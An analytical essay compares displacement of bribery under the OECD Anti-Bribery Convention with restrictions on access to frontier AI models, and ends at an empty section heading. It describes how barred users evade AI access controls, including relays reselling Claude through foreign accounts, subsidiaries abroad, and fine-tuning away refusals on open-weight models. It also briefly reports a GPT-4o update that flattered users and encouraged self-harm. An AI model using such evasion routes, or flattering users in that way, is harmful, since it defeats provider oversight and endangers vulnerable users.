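# Do restrictions on access to AI models push misuse to intermediaries abroad?

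## Background: displacement, intermediaries and access to AI models

In the study of regulation, displacement occurs when a restriction causes people to continue the restricted conduct elsewhere or by other means. Companies and governments now restrict who may use the most capable AI models, partly to keep them from people who would use them to do harm. These restrictions may reduce harmful use, but they may also push it to resellers, hosting companies and model developers in countries where the restrictions do not apply. Foreign bribery offers a comparison because an international treaty required only some countries to punish it, and political scientists have studied how firms responded.

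Bio-Rad Laboratories, a Californian maker of medical tests, sold to government hospitals in Vietnam through a local sales office. Sales staff there paid hospital officials in cash, according to *In the Matter of Bio-Rad Laboratories, Inc.* (2014), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When a regional manager raised concerns in 2006, the head of the Vietnam office conceded by email that the company's ethics policy banned the payments, but warned that Bio-Rad would lose 80% of its Vietnamese sales without them. In the same email, the office head proposed that Bio-Rad's Singapore subsidiary sell to a Vietnamese distributor at a deep discount. The distributor would resell at full price and pass part of the money to the officials, so the bribes would continue without Bio-Rad paying them directly. The SEC found that between 2005 and the end of 2009, $2.2 million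 reached officials through agents or distributors, in return for sales of $23.7 million.

Anthropic, an American company, does not allow the use of its model Claude in China. Yet six of the roughly 30 tenants of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district sell access to it, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes how customers pay in yuan through a phone app and the reseller forwards their requests to Claude, or to OpenAI's ChatGPT, through accounts registered abroad.

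The distributor and the reseller are both intermediaries, third parties between the person who wants something done and the one who does or supplies it.

### The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention

The treaty behind the comparison is the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997). The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an association of mostly rich countries. Governments signed the Convention in Paris on 17 December 1997, and it took effect on 15 February 1999. The OECD counts 46 parties, including all its members and eight other countries. Each party must make it a crime to offer, promise or give a foreign official an undue advantage to win or keep business. It must hold companies liable as well as individuals, and if it prosecutes its nationals for other offences committed abroad, it must also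 prosecute them for bribes paid abroad. A working group of the parties monitors compliance.

The Convention's duty covers those who pay bribes. Its parties are home to most of the firms in a position to pay them. OECD's *Fighting foreign bribery* puts the parties' share at over two-thirds of world exports and almost 90% of outward foreign direct investment. Vietnam is not a party, so the Convention does not require it to prosecute a Vietnamese distributor who bribes a Vietnamese hospital.

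The Convention's offence covers bribes given "directly or through intermediaries", so using a middleman does not exempt a firm from a member country. In practice, though, a middleman makes the payment harder to connect to the firm. The SEC noted that no US national took part in Bio-Rad's scheme in Vietnam and that the scheme made no use of interstate commerce, and it based its finding of unlawful bribery on the company's conduct in Russia. It applied a US statute from 1977, twenty years older than the Convention. The case therefore illustrates how a firm can pass bribes through a local company, but it is not evidence of the Convention's effects.

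No treaty restricts access to AI models. For AI, "member country" therefore means a country that imposes or would impose such a restriction, and "non-member country" means one that the restriction does not bind.

### How people reach a model

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. A closed model runs only on servers controlled or authorised by its provider, the company that develops it and sells access to it. Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter an open-weight model. One of the four main ways to reach a model is through a relay, an unofficial reseller like those in Haidian, which passes users' requests to the provider through accounts the relay controls.

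| Route | Who runs the model | What the provider sees | What the provider can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase | The provider | The account, the requests and the answers | A request, an account, or the model as a whole |
| Authorised cloud company | The cloud company | Depends on the contract; on Amazon's service, neither requests nor answers | Supply to the cloud company, which can itself suspend customers |
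| Relay | Usually the provider | Requests and answers, under the relay's account and address | A request or a relay's account, but rarely the user |
| Open weights | The user, or a host the user picks | Nothing | Nothing, once the weights are out |

A provider has the most control when customers buy access from it directly. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider that runs its own model can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse, enforce its rules, and repair or withdraw the model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, and went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

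A provider that offers its models through a cloud company sees much less of how they are used. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out Claude and other companies' models through a service called Bedrock, and AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS does not share customers' requests or the model's answers with the developer. A provider can still set conditions. Anthropic requires human review for access to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so AWS keeps all traffic to those models for up to 30 days and AWS staff may read it. Customers who refuse cannot use the models unless they qualify for an exemption. AWS retains nothing for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that automated checks may look for violations of AWS's or the developer's rules, and that AWS may suspend a customer who breaks them or fails to answer its questions. An authorised cloud company is therefore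 also an intermediary, but it has a contract with the provider and a reason to keep it.

A relay has no such contract. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes relays from legitimate resellers on the grounds that relays sell access on their own credentials, do not disclose where requests go, and serve regions that the provider excludes. According to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), the provider sees the relay's internet address instead of the user's, and when it bans an account, the relay's suppliers can set up a new one within hours. If a relay forwards requests faithfully, the provider's servers still produce the answer and its filters can still check and block the request, so Qian overstates the change in concluding that the relay, and no longer the provider, controls the running of the model. But the provider no longer knows who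 is asking, so it cannot shut out a particular person and will struggle to connect requests that one person has spread over many accounts.

Open weights let people run a model without a provider. Casper and colleagues explain that users can switch off any filter outside the model and can undo its trained refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a model behaves. The developer also cannot recall a release. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A company that hosts open-weight models for paying customers could monitor them much as AWS does, but whether it does depends on the company and the law of the country where it operates.

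### Routing, replacement and the leakage rate

Displacement takes two forms. In routing, the restricted party does or gets the same thing through an intermediary. Bio-Rad pays the bribe through the distributor, and the student in Beijing uses Claude through the relay. In replacement, someone the rule does not bind does the act instead or supplies a substitute. A competitor from a non-member country pays the bribe and wins the hospital contract that Bio-Rad would have won, or the student gives up on Claude and uses an open-weight model on a Chinese server.

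Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, make the same distinction for bribery. They use "regulatory leakage" to mean that bribery falls among firms covered by the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention while rising among firms outside it. They treat bribery through intermediaries separately, and report evidence of both in Vietnam. Leakage can happen without any contact between the two groups of firms. In their model, as the Duke Center for International Development summarises it in *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, each firm that enters a market reduces the profit left for the others. So if the risk of punishment keeps some firms out, firms that don't face that risk gain more by bribing their way in.

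The distinction matters for stopping displacement because a provider has some chance of noticing a relay to its own model and cutting it off, but it can't block a substitute model from another company. The two can also be hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model endpoints sold by three such resellers, and 11 failed a check on whether they were serving the advertised model. Replacement can look like routing when a customer pays for a restricted model and unknowingly receives a cheaper, unrestricted one.

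How much displacement a rule causes can be put as a single number, the leakage rate:

leakage rate = increase in the conduct outside the rule ÷ decrease in the conduct inside it

Suppose that firms in member countries pay 100 bribes a year and everyone else pays 20. A new rule cuts the 100 to 40, a decrease of 60, and causes the 20 to rise to 35, an increase of 15. The leakage rate is 15 ÷ 60, or 0.25. A quarter of the reduction has leaked away, yet the total has still fallen, from 120 to 75. Now suppose that the outside figure rises to 110 instead. The increase is 90, the rate is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, and the total has gone up to 150. The general relation is

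net change = decrease inside the rule × (leakage rate − 1)

which is negative when the rate is below 1, zero when it is exactly 1 and positive above that. Some displacement, even a lot of it, is therefore compatible with a rule that works.

The ratio comes from climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's Fourth Assessment Report (IPCC 2007) defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. IISD's *Addressing Carbon Leakage* gives average estimates of 25% from the International Monetary Fund and 13% from the OECD. At these rates, a country that cuts 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide causes 25 or 13 tonnes of new emissions elsewhere, so global emissions still fall by 75 or 87 tonnes.

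The rate is harder to work out for AI. Misuse routed through an intermediary has to count as outside the rule, or a firm that hires a distributor will appear to have stopped its misuse. The numerator should include only the increase caused by the restriction, which a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate while AI use is growing everywhere. Low prices also make this effect harder to isolate. Qian reports that relays sell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, so some of their customers would presumably buy from them even without a ban. The rate also counts all acts equally, however much harm each does. Total harm could therefore rise even when the rate is well below 1, if the few harmful uses that are displaced are the worst ones or move to places where nobody monitors them.

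### Barred use, breach of terms and misuse

A leakage rate also depends on which conduct one counts. Discussions of AI access often conflate use from a barred country, breach of a provider's terms, and misuse. Misuse means using a model to cause serious harm, such as fraud, computer intrusion or weapons work. It is close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls malicious use. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malicious use as someone intentionally using AI to cause harm.

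Misuse of a model and breach of its provider's terms overlap only partly. A student in Beijing who uses Claude to fix a bug in coursework breaches Anthropic's terms, because China is barred, but isn't misusing the model. A swindler in Ohio who writes scam letters with a paid account misuses the model and breaches the terms, from a country where Anthropic sells access. The terms can also bar users in permitted countries. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended its ban to any firm more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the firm operates. A Chinese-owned business in Singapore that uses Claude to draft invoices is now in breach, though Singapore is not barred. Someone who runs a fraud on a downloaded open-weight model whose licence sets no conditions on use is misusing it without breaching any terms.

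Anthropic treats barred use as a danger in itself because, it argues, the law in countries such as China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also argues that these companies could use its models to build military applications or to train rival models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. These arguments concern what ordinary use may lead to, and they do not show that every barred customer is a misuser. Counting all barred customers as misusers would settle by definition whether restrictions push misuse abroad.

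Most of the relay use that researchers have documented is ordinary. Qian describes customers who are professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. Zhang and colleagues traced the services they studied to 187 academic papers, and say they do not regard using such a service as misconduct in itself. Qian also warns that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could plausibly take the same route as a developer looking for cheap code. This is a reasonable inference from how the market is built, but a count of relay customers cannot show how many people with such aims have taken the route, or whether a direct account would have been any harder for them to get.

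## What happened to bribery under the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention

Three studies estimate how firms responded to the Convention. Two use a survey of foreign firms in Vietnam, and the third uses bribery cases from around the world. All three report that firms from member countries bribed less, at least directly, while firms from other countries bribed more. Edmund Malesky of Duke University co-wrote all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were by unconnected researchers.

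### Phase 3

The Convention took effect in 1999, but the researchers look for its effects from 2010, when the parties' working group began to check whether governments were punishing anyone. The group reviews each member country in phases. In Phase 1 it read the country's laws, and in Phase 2, from 2002, it assessed whether the country was applying them properly. In Phase 3 reviewers made site visits and examined individual bribery cases. In their report on Australia, they complained that 28 referrals to the federal police had produced only one case that led to prosecutions. The group adopts reports even if one member objects, so no country can block its own.

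The working group can't force a government to act, so its reports work mainly by embarrassment. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, argue that the reports also gave firms something to fear, since a firm whose conduct was described in one could lose partners, licences and contracts in other member countries. They take 2010 as the turning point because the working group had by then scheduled reviews through 2015, and every government and firm knew when its country would be reviewed. Member countries opened 80 foreign bribery investigations in the four years before Phase 3 and 150 in the four years after. But a handful of countries, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland, accounted for most of the activity, and more than half of the parties did little or nothing.

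### What foreign firms in Vietnam admitted

Once a government starts to prosecute foreign bribery, managers of that country's firms have a new reason to avoid paying bribes and to keep quiet about any they do pay. An ordinary survey can't distinguish a drop in bribery from a drop in willingness to admit it. Jensen and Malesky used the Vietnam Provincial Competitiveness Index, an annual survey of firms. The share of member-country firms that declined to answer its direct question about unofficial payments rose from about 26% before Phase 3 to 33% afterwards. If the newly silent firms were the ones that bribed, reported bribery would have fallen without any change in behaviour.

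They therefore used a list experiment, which lets managers admit to a bribe without identifying themselves as bribers. They randomly gave each firm one of two versions of a question about how it had sped up its business registration. One version listed three harmless activities: following the procedures on a website, hiring a local law or consulting firm to get the licence, and looking for a domestic partner that had already registered. The other version added a fourth, paying an informal charge. Managers wrote down only how many of the activities they had done.

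A manager who answers "two" to the longer list hasn't admitted to bribery, since the two could be the website and the law firm. Because the lists were assigned at random, both groups should have done the harmless things equally often, and any difference between their averages comes from the bribes. Firms with the short list reported 1.629 activities on average and firms with the long list reported 1.882, a difference of 0.253, so about 25% of the firms had paid a bribe at registration.

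The analysis covers 5,689 foreign firms that had entered Vietnam since 2005, grouped by home country and by whether they registered before or after the start of 2010. Among the earlier entrants, firms from member countries were more likely to have bribed than firms from non-member countries, at 30% against 21%. Among the later entrants, the member-country share was eight percentage points lower, at about 22%, while the non-member share had risen to nearly 27%. Taiwanese and Chinese firms accounted for most of that increase. Among British firms, the share fell from 45% to 24% after the United Kingdom passed a new bribery law in 2010.

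These are simple averages, and later entrants may differ from earlier ones in other ways. Jensen and Malesky's preferred estimate adjusts for the survey year and for each firm's industry, size, ownership and location. It is a difference-in-differences, which compares the change among member-country firms with the change among non-member firms over the same period. The result is −19.3 points, because bribery rose by 14.4 points among non-member firms and fell by 4.9 points among member-country firms.

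Member-country firms make up 59% of foreign investors in Vietnam. If the Convention caused the entire increase in bribery by non-member firms, this share converts either set of figures into a rough leakage rate.

| | Simple averages | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Change among member-country firms | −8 points | −4.9 points |
| Change among non-member firms | +6 points | +14.4 points |
| Leakage rate, with firms weighted 59 to 41 | about 0.5 | about 2 |

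Total bribery fell on the simple averages, where the non-member increase offset only half of the reduction, but rose on the adjusted estimate. The Duke Center for International Development states that the non-member increase was large enough to offset the reduction, which is true only of the adjusted figures. Without adjustments, the increase is 5 points with a standard error of 4.8, so chance alone could have produced it. It is clearly different from zero only when the regression controls for the year in which each firm took the survey.

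The Convention may have had nothing to do with the increase in bribery among non-member firms. Jensen and Malesky assumed that bribery was growing among all foreign firms after Vietnam joined the World Trade Organization in 2007, because a booming economy made official favours more valuable, and that member-country firms would have followed the trend without the Convention. On that assumption, the Convention prevented 19.3 points of bribery and shifted none to non-member firms. If the Convention instead caused the increase, bribery among non-member firms cannot be used to estimate what would have happened without it, and the Convention may have reduced bribery among member-country firms by as little as 4.9 points. The 14-point increase could also be partly background trend and partly a result of the Convention. Jensen and Malesky had not expected the increase, and their survey included no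 questions that could explain it.

The evidence that the Convention restrained firms from member countries is firmer. Rich democracies joined, and their firms may have been changing for other reasons, so the researchers compared Japanese and South Korean firms with firms from Taiwan and Singapore, which are about as rich but are not members. The gap between the two pairs still changed by 21 points. Taiwan's sovereignty dispute with China makes it hard for it to join international organisations, so its absence does not reflect a choice against anti-bribery rules.

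A second comparison divided the member countries by whether they had investigated or punished any foreign bribery in the previous year. Firms from countries that had done neither bribed about as often as before, while non-member firms bribed more. Bribery by firms from countries with some enforcement fell by 22.5 points relative to non-member firms. Since bribery by non-member firms rose by 14.4 points, the actual fall was about eight points. Peer review alone may have kept firms from bribing more, but bribery fell only among firms whose governments had shown they might act against it.

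These results cover only bribes that firms paid themselves. A local law or consulting firm may pay the official and send its client a single bill that doesn't itemise the bribe, which lets the client say that it knew nothing. The item about hiring such a firm was deliberately put on both lists, so it cancels out of the difference between the averages. A firm that stopped paying officials in 2010 and hired a law firm to pay them would therefore look like one that had stopped bribing. Jensen and Malesky acknowledge this and claim only that direct bribery fell. On the simple averages, if half of the eight-point reduction had moved to law firms and agents, the leakage rate would be about 1 instead of 0.5, and total bribery would not have fallen.

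A separate list experiment covered government contracts, where bribes are usually more serious than a payment to speed up a registration. It found that 19.3% of firms competing for such contracts had paid an official a commission. Firms from member countries were about 14 percentage points less likely to have done so than firms from non-member countries, but that estimate varies with the method. The question also covered only the past year, so the results can't show whether anything changed in 2010.

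### Why firms outside the treaty might bribe more

To explain the unexpected increase, Chapman and colleagues built a model in which the firms that enter a foreign market share a limited profit. A firm can enter cleanly or pay a bribe, which guarantees entry but adds an upfront cost. Before deciding, each firm has to estimate the other firms' costs as well as its own, because those costs determine how crowded the market will be. The treaty adds a risk of punishment to the cost of a bribe, but only for some of the firms.

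In an invented example, a market yields a profit of 120, which the entrants share equally, and officials let nobody in without a bribe. Two firms from member countries, A and B, would each spend 25 on entry, including the bribe. Two less efficient firms from non-member countries, C and D, would spend 28 and 35. A, B and C enter and receive 40 each. D stays out because a fourth entrant would cut every share to 30, less than the 35 it would spend.

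The treaty now adds an expected punishment of 20 for A and B, which raises their costs to 45. C and D both find it worthwhile to enter. A third firm would then receive only 40, which is less than A's and B's costs, so they stay out. Bribes by member-country firms fall from two to none and bribes by other firms rise from one to two, so the leakage rate is 0.5.

In the model, a firm under the treaty can also subcontract the bribe to a firm outside it. Suppose a local agent charges A and B a fee of 3 each to pay the bribe for them, and hiring the agent cuts their expected punishment from 20 to 1. Their costs are now 29 each, so both return to the market alongside C, and D drops out again. A survey of direct payments would find no bribery by member-country firms, but officials would collect three bribes, as many as before the treaty. In this example, routing prevents replacement because A and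 B can stay in the market by hiring an agent, which leaves no room for D.

In the example, the leakage rate also cannot exceed 1 if each entrant pays one bribe, because raising some firms' costs cannot increase the number of firms that a market will support. For total bribery to rise, as the adjusted Vietnamese figures suggest it did, something else has to change. For instance, entrants might bribe more often than the firms they replace.

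Chapman and colleagues checked several of the model's implications against the eight waves of the same Vietnamese survey from 2010 to 2017. The model predicts that unproductive firms rely most on bribes to enter the market because they have little hope in fair competition, and more productive firms did bribe less. After Phase 3 began, countries that enforce the Convention also supplied a smaller share of the firms and capital entering Vietnam, while non-member countries and weak enforcers supplied a larger share. The model predicts this shift, although investment from other Asian economies might have grown faster in those years anyway. The survey has no direct measure of which firms competed with each other, so the researchers could not show that non-member firms bribed more because their rivals had pulled back.

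### Passing bribes through Vietnamese businesses

The same study provides the best-known evidence that firms route bribes through intermediaries. Firms from countries that enforce the Convention were more likely to pass their bribes through Vietnamese subcontractors, whereas firms from non-member countries had less reason to hide their bribes. According to the Duke Center for International Development, the amount of monitoring and enforcement in a firm's home country affected whether it used an intermediary. This fits the idea that firms hire subcontractors to avoid punishment, since a firm that faces no prosecution at home gains little by paying someone else to take the risk.

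*Bribery Transfer Among Foreign‐Invested Firms in Vietnam* (Vuong, Bach and Vu, 2025) found a similar result in later waves of the survey, from 2017 to 2020. Investors from OECD countries were more likely than others to subcontract bribery to intermediaries. So were subsidiaries of multinational corporations and firms that paid larger bribes, which again suggests that firms use intermediaries when they have more to lose. But larger firms, and firms that had been in Vietnam longer, tended to handle the bribes themselves. Fear of punishment doesn't obviously explain that, because large firms are attractive targets for prosecutors. A simpler explanation is that newcomers hire intermediaries because they don't yet know whom to pay or how.

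That explanation matters because both findings compare firms from different countries. Firms from OECD countries may have used local agents and lawyers more than other firms did even before the treaty. The survey by Vuong and colleagues begins seven years after Phase 3, so it cannot show whether subcontracting increased when enforcement did. The link to home-country enforcement makes the treaty a more plausible cause, but countries that enforce the Convention also differ from others in many ways that could affect how their firms do business.

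Both studies also cover a single host country, Vietnam, where displacement is especially likely because bribery is common and firms from member and non-member countries compete for the same opportunities. Displacement could be much lower where few non-member firms operate or where the local authorities prosecute the subcontractor.

### Bribery cases from around the world

Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, tested for replacement outside Vietnam. They assembled 1,445 alleged cases between 2000 and 2019 in which a firm from one country bribed an official of another. A government that starts to prosecute its own firms will produce more cases even if the firms are bribing less. The increase in cases brought by member countries, from 259 in 2005–2009 to 641 in 2010–2014, therefore does not show that bribery more than doubled.

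The researchers therefore dropped the 787 cases that first came to light in the firm's home country. Of the remaining 658, 307 first emerged in the country where the firm paid the bribe, 231 in the United States as a third country, and 120 in other third countries. The researchers then compared countries that had entered Phase 3 with countries that had not, in the years before and after each country's entry. The comparison group includes non-members and members still waiting for their review. Most members did not wait long, and 37 had entered by 2014.

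Six years after countries entered Phase 3, their cases had fallen by about one per country per year relative to the comparison group. These countries had averaged only 0.74 cases a year beforehand, so a fall in their own cases cannot account for the whole change. Either cases had increased in the comparison group, or they would have increased in the Phase 3 countries without the reviews. Crippa and colleagues found no similar change when they repeated the analysis using the dates of Phase 2, which supports the choice of Phase 3 as the turning point.

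To separate the fall inside the rule from an increase outside it, they reasoned that non-member firms can replace member-country firms only where the two compete. They measured how strongly exporters from country i compete with exporters from country j in a third country, z:

competition = similarity of i's and j's exports × (j's exports to z ÷ world exports to z)

For example, China supplies a larger share of Philippine imports than Germany does, so Italian firms in the Philippines face more competition from China than from Germany if both countries' goods are equally similar to Italy's. The researchers added up this measure of competition over all the countries that had not entered Phase 3. They then used the total to divide pairs of countries (a firm's home country and the country where it might bribe) into three equal groups.

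Phase 3 changed the gap in bribery by −0.0007 cases per pair per year where competition was low, −0.001 where it was moderate and −0.002 where it was high. The researchers argued that comparison firms in the low-competition group had no reason to respond, so the whole change in that group came from compliance. They assumed that compliance had the same effect in the other two groups and attributed the rest of the change there to leakage.

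| Competition | Movement of the gap | Compliance | Inferred leakage | Leakage rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.0007 | −0.0007 | 0 (assumed) | 0 | −0.0007 |
| Middling | −0.001 | −0.0007 (assumed) | +0.0003 | 0.43 | −0.0004 |
| High | −0.002 | −0.0007 (assumed) | +0.0013 | 1.86 | +0.0006 |

Phase 3 prevented about seven cases a year for every 10,000 pairs of countries. Where competition was moderate, about three new cases appeared elsewhere, and where it was high, about thirteen did. The estimates therefore imply that stricter enforcement increased bribery overall in the most competitive markets.

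Whether it really did depends heavily on the assumption of constant compliance. Competitive markets may have had more bribery by member-country firms to begin with, and so more for Phase 3 to prevent. If compliance in the high group were −0.002, there would be no leakage there. Just over half that amount would be enough to reverse the conclusion. Compliance and leakage must add up to 0.002, so the leakage rate falls below 1 once compliance exceeds 0.001, which is not much more than the assumed 0.0007.

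Rounding makes the rates look more exact than they are. A figure of −0.002 could stand for anything from −0.0015 to −0.0025, which puts the rate for the high group between about 1.1 and 2.6 even if compliance is constant. The rate for the middling group could be zero. In a second test, Crippa and colleagues divided markets at the median level of competition and followed them year by year. Phase 3 had a statistically significant effect only in the more competitive half. They take this as a sign of leakage, and it may be one, but it leaves little evidence for the starting assumption that firms in less competitive markets complied.

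The largest difficulty comes from the cases that American authorities brought first, which make up about a third of the 658. Without them, the estimated influence of competition shrinks to a fifth of its size and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate is about as precise as before, so the smaller sample is not the main reason. Once other governments had begun to police their own firms, American prosecutors may have paid more attention to firms from countries outside Phase 3. The data would then show more cases against these firms even if they were bribing no more than before. Leaving out the cases that emerged first in the host country instead makes the influence of competition clearer.

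Even if the rates are right for an average pair of countries, they do not give a leakage rate for the world. Forty-one countries entered Phase 3. About 150 never did, and most of those have few firms working abroad. If a third of the pairs involving those 150 countries were high-competition, and each gained 0.0013 cases, that would add about 13 cases a year. But the usable cases worldwide average only 33 a year, and few of them involve firms from non-member countries. In a list of the 17 countries whose firms had at least ten cases that started abroad, China, with 12, is the only non-member. (The list's rows add up to 998 cases, although it should be drawn from only 658.) The global estimates are therefore some evidence that replacement increases with competition, but weak evidence of how much bribery the Convention displaced.

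An older study of trade supports an earlier step in the argument, that firms under the Convention pull back from corrupt markets. *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (D'Souza 2009) used differences in when exporting countries implemented the Convention to estimate its effect on their sales to more and less corrupt countries. Jensen and Malesky report its finding that the Convention reduced exports to highly corrupt countries. Because the study measured only exports, it can show that firms under the Convention lost business but not that anyone paid bribes to win that business.

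### Hidden routing and the OECD's case counts

The global study measures replacement by competitors and was not designed to detect bribes routed through intermediaries. When such a bribe comes to light, the dataset attributes it to the firm behind it. For example, it counts Bio-Rad's payments in Vietnam as an American case, even though the company used a subsidiary in Singapore. But the dataset doesn't include undiscovered bribes, so it can't distinguish a firm that stopped bribing from one that hid its bribes by using a more discreet distributor.

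If Phase 3 prompted firms to hide their bribes better, some of the apparent compliance in the global study is routing. The list experiment would miss routing too, because it excludes payments through intermediaries by design. Both studies could therefore overstate the reduction in bribery, even though they agree. Routing would also make the leakage rates too low, since routed bribes count as outside the rule.

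Intermediaries took part in 93 of the 115 foreign bribery cases (81%) that member countries concluded against companies between January 2014 and June 2018, according to the OECD's *Foreign Bribery and the Role of Intermediaries, Managers and Gender* (2020). In almost all of those cases, the intermediary made at least one of the payments to the official. An earlier OECD report found intermediaries in 75% of cases concluded between 1999 and 2014.

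The rise from 75% to 81% does not necessarily show that firms adapted to Phase 3. The earlier report covered 427 enforcement actions against individuals as well as companies, while the later one covered only companies, which may be more likely than individuals to have used an agent. Both reports also date cases by when they ended, which can be many years after the bribe, so some cases that closed after 2014 will concern payments from before Phase 3.

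Both reports cover only cases that ended after the Convention took effect, so their figures can't show whether intermediaries were less common in earlier decades. Some companies were already using them before the Convention. The OECD report describes a company lawyer who, starting in 1990, drew up false agreements to conceal payments to an agent who passed money to Brazilian officials. American firms have had a reason to hide foreign bribes since 1977, when US law first prohibited them, and a firm may need a local agent to do business in an unfamiliar country.

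Concluded cases are also an unrepresentative sample of bribes. Intermediaries may be more common in these cases than among bribes in general, because an agent's contract and invoices can give investigators a trail to follow, or less common, because agents can be effective at hiding bribes. The cases also come only from countries that enforce the Convention, so they do not show how often firms that face no such enforcement use intermediaries. The Vietnamese survey allows a comparison between firms that face enforcement and firms that don't, but only for one country.

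## Who restricts access to frontier AI models, and how

Restrictions on access to the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, come mainly from the companies that sell them. OpenAI and Anthropic each limit sales to certain countries, and Anthropic also bars some firms because of who owns them. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models. These rules bar different people because some depend on country, some on ownership and some on nationality.

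| Would-be user | Country lists (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Ownership rule (Anthropic) | Nationality order (US government, June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese student in Beijing | Barred | Does not apply | Barred |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Chinese citizen living in Paris | Allowed | Does not apply | Barred |
| German engineer in San Francisco on a work visa | Allowed | Does not apply | Barred |
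| American citizen in Ohio | Allowed | Does not apply | Allowed |

The table follows the wording of the rules, but in practice the June order cut off all five, including the American, because Anthropic could not quickly check its customers' nationalities.

### Country lists and ownership

OpenAI lists nearly 190 countries and territories where customers may use its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are not on the list. OpenAI may suspend anyone who uses the API or offers access to it anywhere not on the list, so a relay service in Singapore that passes on requests from students in Beijing breaks the rules even though Singapore is listed. The list has no obvious relation to the risk of misuse, since it includes Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen, and scammers in any listed country can open accounts.

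OpenAI did not always enforce the list. China's government had long blocked the ChatGPT app, but Chinese developers could still build products on the API. In June 2024, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI had sent Chinese developers memos warning that it would start to block them in July. Alibaba and Zhipu, two Chinese companies with their own models, promptly posted notices inviting those developers to switch. Developers therefore had alternatives before the block began, though the notices don't show how many switched. Relays in China now sell access to ChatGPT as well as Claude, so GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* went too far when it concluded in July that developers in China could no longer use OpenAI's technology to build their tools.

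Restricting access by country doesn't stop a barred company from buying through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic gave this as the reason for its September 2025 ownership rule, saying that companies from China and other unsupported regions were still using its services, in some cases through subsidiaries incorporated abroad. The rule covers any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction. Ownership above 50% is the clearest case, and indirect ownership counts, so a Chinese parent company can't avoid the rule by placing a holding company between itself and the subsidiary.

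Ten months later, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, had used overseas entities and cloud services to access Claude. Anthropic responded by stepping up efforts to detect them.

### Identity checks

A provider has to know who its customers are to enforce rules about who may buy. Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual may have to present a passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie. Someone who verifies on behalf of an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Most customers do not face a check when they sign up. Anthropic says the checks cover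 "a few use cases", and it may ask customers to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of a routine review.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's updated policy took effect on 12 November. Under the policy, people and businesses in unsupported areas, and overseas companies controlled from those areas, are ineligible to use Claude. Accessing Claude from an unsupported area or reselling access without authorisation can lead to an identity check.

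Under that policy, a Chinese passport should not disqualify anyone, because access depends on location and control. One user said that a review had accepted a Chinese passport but that Anthropic later revoked access, while others said they kept their accounts after similar checks. Anthropic may have had other evidence about where the people who lost access were living. As of 12 November, it had published no totals for checks or closures, so the users' posts can't show how often the checks catch barred users or shut out permitted ones.

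### Reserving a model for vetted customers

Providers can also limit a model to customers they have approved. In April 2026 Anthropic offered a small group of industry partners a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were to use it to find flaws before attackers did. Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, reports that access was limited to a short list of countries, companies and other organisations, and that Canada's government was added in early June.

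On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which differ in their safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who gets past them will usually gain little of use to an attacker.

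The classifiers restrict requests, so a relay with a Fable 5 account can give its customers only the same limited model that everyone else gets. Vetting restricts who can use the model, so an approved organisation that shared its Mythos 5 account would pass on the stronger capabilities too. But the approved group is small and Anthropic knows who is in it, which should make a leak easier to trace than one among millions of ordinary accounts.

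### The US order of June 2026

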